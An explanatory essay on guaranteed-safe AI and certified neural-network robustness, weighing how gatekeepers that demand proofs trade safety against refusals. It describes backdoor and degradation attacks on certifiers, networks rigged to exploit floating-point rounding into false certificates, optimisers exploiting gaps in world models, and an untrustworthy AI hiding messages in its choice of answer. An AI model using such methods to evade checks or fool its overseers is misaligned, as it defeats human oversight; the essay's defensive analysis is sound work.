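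An electricity grid can't stop safely the way a car can, so its backup has to be a working controller, and the loss depends on how good that controller is. Suppose the usual way of running a grid costs 100 an hour and an AI system's schedules cost 90. If the gatekeeper refuses 40% of the schedules and the operators use the usual method instead, the average cost is 94. The refusals lose 40% of the possible saving, but the grid is still cheaper to run than before.

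### Needless refusals

The option to refuse also has a drawback, because a system may refuse unnecessarily. Leino, Zhang and colleagues (2022) show in *Degradation Attacks on Certifiably Robust Neural Networks* that any defence that checks a classifier's local robustness on each input, even exactly, rejects some inputs that the classifier labels correctly and that no permitted attack could have turned into an error.

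In a variant of the earlier example, pictures again lie along a line that the classifier splits at 0, with a radius of 1, but every unaltered dog picture is at 1.5 or above and every unaltered cat picture is at −1.5 or below. An attacker can move a dog picture only as far as 0.5, so the classifier never gives a wrong label. But if the attacker moves a dog picture from 1.5 to 0.7, the check fails because the split lies within 1 of the altered picture, and the classifier refuses a picture it would have labelled correctly. A better verifier wouldn't help, because the check considers altered versions of an already altered picture.

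A gatekeeper that relies on sensors has a similar weakness. Suppose robots must stay 1.7 metres apart and each robot's measured position can be wrong by 0.1 metres, so the gatekeeper must require a measured distance of at least 1.9 metres. An attacker who tampers with the sensors, but stays within the allowed error, can make robots that are 2 metres apart appear 1.8 metres apart, and the gatekeeper will refuse a safe movement. The guarantee still holds, but the attacker has made the robots less useful.

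Attackers might deliberately make certification fail. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021) showed in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* that an attacker who corrupts 1% of a classifier's training data can lower its certified robustness by up to 95 percentage points whenever a hidden trigger appears in the input. The classifier then has to rely on its fallback, which may be a person. This attack targets proofs about networks, so it wouldn't work directly on a gatekeeper that checks actions. But an attacker who corrupted the AI system's training could still make it propose actions that have no proof.

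Some refusals are useful, even in classifiers. *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification* (2020) found that correctly classified inputs usually have a much larger robustness radius than misclassified ones. Rejecting inputs with a small radius therefore removes many errors, and improved accuracy in the experiments.

An agent has an advantage over a classifier because it can have a fallback when its action is refused. A classifier that refuses a picture gives no answer, while Mehmood and colleagues' robots followed their stored plans until the checker accepted a new one. A needless refusal then causes only a delay or a detour, unless an attacker can keep triggering refusals.

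### Guarding against one kind of error

The standard guarantee for a classifier rules out every change of label, but many users are worried about only some of those changes. A spam filter, for example, needs a guarantee only for messages it labels as spam, because spammers try to pass spam off as ordinary mail and nobody does the reverse.

*Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks* (Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) presents a network designed for this one-sided problem. Its score is a convex function, so its graph never drops below any of its tangents. Suppose the score is x² − 1 and a positive score means "spam". At x = 2, the score is 3 and the slope is 4, so the tangent reaches zero after a move of 3/4. The score can't reach zero any sooner, so the certified radius is 0.75, compared with a true distance of 1. This method doesn't work for negative scores,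 because convexity doesn't limit how quickly the score can rise.

This proof needs only one forward and one backward pass through the network. On CIFAR-10 pictures of cats and dogs, it took 0.0018 seconds per picture, against 5.78 seconds for randomized smoothing. Pfrommer and colleagues compared the certified radii with those of two-sided methods on four tasks: similar digits, types of malware, shirts and T-shirts, and cats and dogs.

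| Limit on the attacker | Radius of the one-sided network |
|---|---|
| Sum of all changes | similar to or larger than every rival's; about 100 times smoothing's on malware |
| Euclidean distance | usually slightly smaller than smoothing's |
| Change per value | similar to smoothing's; much smaller than a specialised network's on digits and shirts |

Under the two limits that most CIFAR-10 benchmarks use, the one-sided network did no better at certification than its rivals. Pfrommer and colleagues proved that a convex network can label every cat and dog in the training set correctly. But the one they trained, without an added step that transforms the input, labelled only 73.4% of those pictures correctly and 57.3% of new ones, where guessing gives 50%. Here too, training failed to find a good provable network even though one exists.

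Another approach keeps an ordinary set of labels but proves less about them. *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, a 2018 paper, defined guarantees that cover only the mistakes that matter. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing*, extended the idea to larger networks. The certified radius for a costly mistake is

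R = σ/2 × (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)),

where p is the probability of the winning label under noise and q is that of the likeliest costly label. Suppose a car's camera sees a pedestrian with σ = 0.5. Among the noisy copies, 60% receive the label "adult", 30% "child" and 2% "empty road". The radius that rules out every change of label is 0.19. If the car only has to avoid "empty road", the radius is 0.58, three times as large, and the network is the same. Xin and colleagues prove that this radius is never smaller than the standard one. They also trained networks to increase it and largely kept their overall accuracy.

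Safety rules for actions are inherently one-sided, because the gatekeeper has to prove that an action is acceptably safe but not that it is the best one available. Ammann notes that developers can specify performance separately from safety. The gatekeeper can therefore check a simple rule while the AI system handles everything else.

A one-sided guarantee can still reduce accuracy. Incer and colleagues' malware classifier, which had such a guarantee, caught less malware than an unrestricted one. In some safety problems, refusing an action is also dangerous, as when a grid operator has to cut power to one district to prevent a wider blackout.

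### Many acceptable answers

An agent that can't prove one delivery route safe can propose another, whereas a classifier can't switch to a label that is easier to certify, because only one label is right. If each proposal had an independent 10% chance of passing, at least one of twenty would pass 88% of the time.

Real proposals are less independent than that. If nobody can rule out that a new pipe coating is poisonous, every plan that uses it will fail certification. The water company can use an older coating instead, and its loss is then the difference in cost or quality.

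In Bengio and colleagues' exploding bandit, a guardrail with a valid guarantee would refuse all ten arms on the first pull in most episodes. With a hundred arms, it would refuse them all in less than 1% of episodes. But the permitted arms have at most two features, and on average half of an arm's features count, so the agent can expect an average reward of only about 1. A guardrail with access to the hidden list would permit arms with an average reward of 2. Having more arms would also help the agent learn, since pulling different permitted arms would reveal which features count, and the guardrail could then permit better arms.

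The closest thing to a test of this advantage is Jin and colleagues' shield, which raised the agent's reward by searching for the best safe replacement for a blocked action.

One of Ammann's other ideas conflicts with the agent's freedom to choose among acceptable actions. An untrustworthy AI system could hide a message in its choice of answer, so Ammann suggests requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The system could then only give that answer or decline, which would put it in the classifier's position of having one answer to certify and no alternatives. Ammann's weaker option is to limit how much information the choice can carry. A system that chooses freely among 1,024 acceptable plans can send ten bits, while one limited to eight plans can send three. A user who trusts the system less would have to allow it fewer choices and probably accept more refusals.

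### Choosing the domain

Certified classifiers lost little accuracy on handwritten digits but far more on photographs, so the loss depends heavily on the task. Proponents of guaranteed-safe AI plan to choose tasks that are well suited to proof.

Ammann favours domains that scientists understand well and where small differences don't quickly grow into large ones. Her examples include electricity grids, supply chains and some research processes. She thinks the approach is less suitable for problems that depend on what particular people do. She also doesn't expect it to produce a safe chatbot, because nobody can formally specify safety for open-ended conversation.

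Even in a good domain, certification would refuse some useful actions. To show that a virus can't infect people, Ammann suggests modelling how each of its proteins interacts with each protein on the surface of human cells. If none of these interactions could let the virus into a cell, it can't infect people, and nobody has to simulate a whole body. She acknowledges that the test would reject some helpful gene therapies, which have to enter cells to work.

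Critics have asked how much useful work would be left, and one wanted an estimate of the share of economically valuable work for which developers could prove that an answer is correct and unique. Nobody seems to have published one. Excluding open-ended conversation and the behaviour of individuals would rule out most teaching, negotiation and customer service. Much software would remain, because engineers know the rules by which computers operate, but proofs about software have historically taken a lot of skilled labour. Ammann expects AI to do more of that labour and argues that many narrow applications could add up to broad coverage.

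Hatfield-Dodds objects that advocates discuss closed, well-understood domains when arguing that guarantees are feasible, but current or near-future AI in general when arguing that they are necessary. He adds that the two arguments often come from different advocates.

Choosing suitable domains therefore lowers the loss within each application but may leave much of the work without a guarantee. Suppose that suitable domains hold 20% of the value that AI could provide and that certification loses 5% of that value. If a law allowed only guaranteed systems, 81% of the total value would be lost. If developers used other safety methods in the remaining domains, certification would lose only 1% of the total, but the other 80% would come from systems without a guarantee. Ammann doesn't claim that the approach covers every risk from AI, and she recommends it as one of several safety methods.

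## Which differences make certifying actions more costly?

A formula defines exactly which altered pictures a robustness proof must cover, but people have to build the set of plausible ways the world might respond to an AI system's action. If they leave out the way it actually responds, the gatekeeper can permit a harmful action even though the proof is valid. Widening the set reduces that risk but makes the gatekeeper block more good actions. Long plans, unpredictable people and AI systems that search for gaps in the world model make these problems worse.

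### A set that somebody has to build

We can check whether an altered picture belongs to a perturbation set by measuring its distance from the original, but we have no similar way to check whether the real world belongs to a plausible set. The bound on harm that Bengio and colleagues proved holds only if the true theory is among the candidates from the start. If it is missing, the posteriors don't show it, because they add up to 1 either way.

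In the earlier example, theory A gives an action a 1% chance of harm and theory B gives it 30%. Suppose both are wrong, and the damage builds up unseen until the fifty-first use. After fifty trials with no visible harm, B's posterior probability is below one in ten million, so the gatekeeper relies on A and permits the fifty-first use, when the harm appears.

Widening the set reduces this danger but loosens the bound. Suppose a warehouse robot moving at 2 metres per second must be able to stop before it reaches a person. Its braking distance is

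v² / (2 × μ × g),

where v is the speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.8) and μ measures the floor's grip. If the engineers assume a dry floor, with μ at least 0.5, the robot needs 0.41 metres. If they also allow for spilled oil, with μ as low as 0.1, it needs 2.04 metres. The narrow set gives a false guarantee on the day somebody spills oil. The wide set keeps the robot two metres from people every day of the year. A sensor that detects oil would allow the shorter distance on dry days, but the engineers would only install one if they had thought of oil.

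Hatfield-Dodds argues that a world model only moves the difficulty elsewhere, and would rather spend the effort on threat modelling, which means listing specific dangers and asking why each would or wouldn't cause a problem. Ammann replies that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that in a formal model they are at least written down where other people can inspect them. This is a fair defence of modelling, but the assumptions could still be false.

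In a later comment, Hatfield-Dodds went further and called it "risible" to claim that sound over-approximations can be tight enough to be useful, but he gave no calculation. The certified shields that Hamel-De le Court and colleagues built are a counterexample to his general claim, since their bounds became sound and useful with enough samples. But those samples came from simulators, which were themselves the environments being modeled, and his claim remains untested for physical systems.

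He also favours monitoring AI systems while they run, and adds that this would be pointless if developers really had a guarantee. Ammann's proposal includes a monitor, which compares what happens with what the model allows and switches to a backup if the two don't match. Monitoring is compatible with a guarantee if the guarantee is conditional, because the proof holds if the model is right and the monitor checks for signs that it isn't. In the example above, though, the monitor would detect nothing unusual in the first fifty uses.

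People writing safety specifications face the same choice between gaps and refusals. In the comments under *Provably Safe AI*, Hatfield-Dodds challenges readers to write a world model and a safety specification for a biology laboratory that block unsafe outcomes without blocking the research of Kevin Esvelt, a biologist known for work on spreading engineered genes through wild species. A strict specification would stop valuable research, but a loose one could let a dangerous experiment through.

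### Does a model have to be exact?

Dickson objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols with complete rules, and that physics, chemistry and biology don't supply such rules for real machines and bodies. Structural engineers model bridges in great detail, but they get estimates of the chance of failure, not guarantees against it. Companies have spent heavily on self-driving cars, but none of the cars comes with a proof that it won't crash.

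Biological effects are much harder to predict. Dickson argues that the only way to predict precisely how a new virus will affect people is to simulate a human body for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered a single, unusually simple cell for 20 simulated minutes, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need data on the body's starting state, and mapping about a millionth of one human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

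Ammann replies that a model has to be accurate but doesn't have to be exact. For example, a model that allows any temperature below 50 degrees is accurate if the temperature turns out to be 31. Complete data about the starting state matter much less for such a model than for one that predicts a single outcome. Dickson's figures about cells and brains therefore count against precise prediction, which Ammann's proposal doesn't require.

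Her example of a useful abstraction is a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind, which learned to play entirely in simulation. The hardest part to model was the contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat. Adding three springs to the simulation approximated this contact well enough for the robot to beat most people. But she acknowledges that this abstraction has no certified limit on its error, so the robot is evidence that simple models can support good performance, but not that they can support a guarantee.

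A range also has to be justified, and Dickson's objection still has some force here. Omohundro thinks that fundamental physics justifies the ranges. He cites the physicist Sean Carroll's argument that the known laws cover everything in ordinary human experience, and points out that engineers already have formal models grounded in those laws. One critic answered that engineers use different simplifications for friction, fluids and optical fibres, fit them to measurements, and add large safety margins to cover what they don't understand. On this view, someone who knew only the fundamental theory couldn't work out how water freezes under high pressure. If the critic is right, the ranges in engineering models are trustworthy only in conditions that people have tested, and a false guarantee is most likely when an AI system proposes something new.

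Ammann's test checks whether a virus can enter human cells, which avoids simulating a body. Dickson notes that a DNA sequence can also do harm if somebody inserts it directly into a cell's DNA with a gene-editing tool, and the test doesn't cover that route. Covering it would strengthen the guarantee but would probably rule out more sequences that are useful. Hatfield-Dodds adds that biologists don't know what all human DNA is or does, so nobody can be sure that a list of routes is complete. Omohundro's list of approved sequences avoids the need to model these routes.

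### How much the outcome can vary

Image classifiers lost accuracy when they were certified against changes that people can barely see. Uncertainty about a person's next decision or a new drug's effects seems much larger, which suggests that certifying an AI's actions would reduce its performance far more.

The size of the set doesn't reliably predict the loss, however, because the bound depends on how much the outcome varies across the set. Neural networks are unusually sensitive to small changes in their input, whereas the load on a steel bridge's beams rises by only about 1% if traffic is 1% heavier than planned. Engineers can therefore allow for a wide range of traffic without making the bridge useless. Certifying actions could likewise lose less performance than certifying labels in tasks where uncertainty is large but outcomes change gradually.

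People aren't well behaved in this sense. Dickson gives the example of a chatbot whose answers must never spread misinformation. Whoever receives an answer might post it online, put it in a political speech or email it to a stranger, and even a genuine photograph can mislead people when taken out of context. Almost any answer could do some harm in some such case, so a gatekeeper that considered them all would refuse nearly everything. A critic asked Ammann how anyone could build a sound over-approximation of human psychology, and nobody seems to have published one. If the plausible set has to include a reader who can be talked into anything, the AI system can't safely send any message.

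Crowds are easier to model than individuals, which is why Ammann accepts problems where individual choices average out. Suppose each of a million households has an independent 10% chance of running a kettle. The total will almost always be within 1% of 100,000 kettles. But if a popular television programme ends and most households boil water together, a guarantee that assumed independence will be false. A model that allows every household to switch on at once would be sound, but the grid's operators would have to hold enough power for a million kettles when they usually need enough for 100,000.

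### Plans that take many steps

A classifier's proof covers one decision, but a plan has to stay safe at every step, and prediction errors can grow along the way. Suppose each step of a robot's movement multiplies the existing error in its predicted position by 1.1 and adds up to 1 centimetre. The total can reach 16 centimetres after 10 steps and 11.6 metres after 50. If the robot corrects itself, so that each step multiplies the old error by 0.9, the total never exceeds 10 centimetres. Measuring the robot's true position also removes most of the accumulated error, which is why one would certify a short period, measure again and then renew the certificate. Ammann notes that a shorter period leaves less time to prove that the next one is safe. With a backup controller, the checker may need to look only a couple of steps ahead.

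A verifier that accounts for the growing error will reject long plans, which makes the system less useful. If the model omits a source of error, the guarantee is false, and a longer plan gives that error more time to cause harm. Renewing the guarantee with new measurements helps with both problems, but only when the measurements reveal the harm before it becomes irreversible. For example, a factory that slowly contaminates the groundwater could pass daily checks for years.

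### An AI system that searches for gaps

Suppose one in every thousand plans that pass the gatekeeper is dangerous because of something missing from the model. Picking a passing plan at random would give a dangerous one 0.1% of the time. An AI system that compares 10,000 passing plans will see about ten dangerous ones. If those ten also score best, perhaps because they take a shortcut that nobody realised was unsafe, a system that is good at finding high scores will choose one of them, even if it has no aim of causing harm.

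Bengio and colleagues proved their bound for every action at once, so the system can't get around it by searching harder if the truth is in the plausible set. A capable optimiser therefore doesn't add to the refusals. But it makes omitting the truth from the set more dangerous, which raises the risk of a false guarantee.

In the comments under *Provably Safe AI*, Omohundro separates uncertainty that an adversary can't influence, where ordinary probability is enough, from events that look random but that an adversary could control. Mechanical engineers know how steel beams bend, for example, but someone who tampered with their manufacture could make them fail in ways the engineers' model excludes. He proposes modeling the weak points in the assumptions too. That enlarges the plausible set, so the gatekeeper would refuse some structures that are sound.

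Software seems to avoid many of these problems because engineers know its rules exactly, and ARIA has shifted its programme's main focus for applications from physical systems towards cybersecurity. Proofs can show that a program never overflows its own memory, but proving that it can't harm other software is harder. A series of ordinary requests might trigger an unknown bug in a remote database server, and an AI system that is good at finding bugs would be more likely to find it. Ruling out such harm would require a model of every server the program could contact.

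The bet over an unpickable lock raises the same difficulty. One participant asked whether a key-shaped electronic device with adjustable cuts and pressure sensors would count as a pick. If the specification didn't cover such a device, a burglar could open the lock even if the proof was correct. Goldhaber, who accepted Hatfield-Dodds's offer, wins only if someone makes at least three copies of a formally verified lock by the end of 2026 and the lock then withstands expert attempts to pick it. He later put his chances below 10% because no relevant project had started. His estimate is weak evidence about whether such a lock is possible, since nobody seems to have tried to make one.

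Ammann limits the proposal to AI systems that could help people cause harm on a large scale but could not discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone. This excludes the optimisers most likely to find a gap in the physics, but not those that find gaps in software or in an engineer's list of hazards.

### Proofs that fail inside the computer

Image classifiers avoid most of these difficulties, yet some of their certificates have been false because computers round numbers and verifiers usually ignore the rounding. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found images that fooled a network that a verifier had certified as robust. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) extended such attacks to certified radii and proposed using interval arithmetic to track the rounding.

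Certificates based on a network's Lipschitz constant looked safer because they underestimate robustness, and that margin might absorb the rounding errors. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested this on a certifier whose software came with a formal proof. On normally trained networks, false certificates existed only for changes of about two millionths of the brightness range or less. At the usual radii, a search of the test images found none.

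Murray then rigged the networks. In the MNIST network, he added a million to the output of every unit in the last hidden layer and cancelled the addition in the next layer. In exact arithmetic this makes almost no difference, and the certificates stay the same. But near a million, the network's 32-bit numbers are 1/16 apart, so a signal of 0.30 is rounded to 0.3125. Many such errors together can change a label. Accuracy fell from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. Murray refuted 24 of those certificates by finding pictures within the certified radius that the network labelled differently. On similarly rigged networks, he refuted 204 certificates for pictures of clothing and 370 for CIFAR-10, which was 7.9% of the CIFAR-10 total. His search could have missed others.

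The attack requires control of the network's weights, so it matters most when a user doesn't trust whoever trained the network. Murray's fix was a certifier that also bounds rounding error. For the normally trained networks, the table gives the percentage of test images that each version certifies with the correct label.

| Dataset | Ignoring rounding | Covering rounding | Covering rounding, with extra measurements before release |
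|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.31 |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 79.54 | 78.47 | 79.08 |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95 | 16.96 | 27.52 |

Accounting for the omitted error avoided possible false guarantees but reduced the number of certificates. The loss was tiny on MNIST but exceeded half of the certificates on CIFAR-10, where the images have more values and the certified radius is smaller relative to them. The loss disappeared when the networks ran with 64-bit numbers, while with 16-bit numbers the new certifier could certify nothing. It also certified nothing on the rigged networks at the usual radii. That was correct for the certificates Murray had refuted, though it probably withheld many valid ones too.

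Other tools still have this weakness. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that many verifiers assume exact arithmetic. In earlier years the competition accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits very slightly, so one verifier could prove a property, another could refute it, and the judges could count both as correct. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample's input must meet the stated limits exactly. If its output misses them by no more than 0.0001, it still earns full points but doesn't count against a verifier that proved the property. The verdict in a borderline case still depends on which software runs the network. One reason, according to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), is that the competition's file format doesn't fix the order of the calculations,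 so the same network can give different results on different machines.

Verifiers can have ordinary bugs as well. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes a set of test problems in which every property is false and the counterexamples are hard to find. A verifier that reports a proof of any of these properties probably has a bug.

A gatekeeper that checks a proposed action has an easier task than a verifier that analyses a large network. Its calculations can be short enough to run with 64-bit numbers or exact fractions, so rounding should have little effect. Omohundro adds that small unpredictable errors in computers don't prevent a proof, provided the proof bounds everything the computers might do.

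Dickson raises the same worry about the whole machine. If a DNA synthesiser comes with a proof, the buyer still has to know that the proof describes that particular machine, and that it has no manufacturing defect or hidden way around the gatekeeper. Ammann suggests cryptographic checks that tie a proof to a particular system, but acknowledges that these work only if the buyer can trust the hardware. Dickson expects buyers would need continuous inspections, with access to designs and source code, and leading AI companies would probably refuse them. Such inspections would make a guarantee more expensive, but they wouldn't make the gatekeeper refuse more actions.
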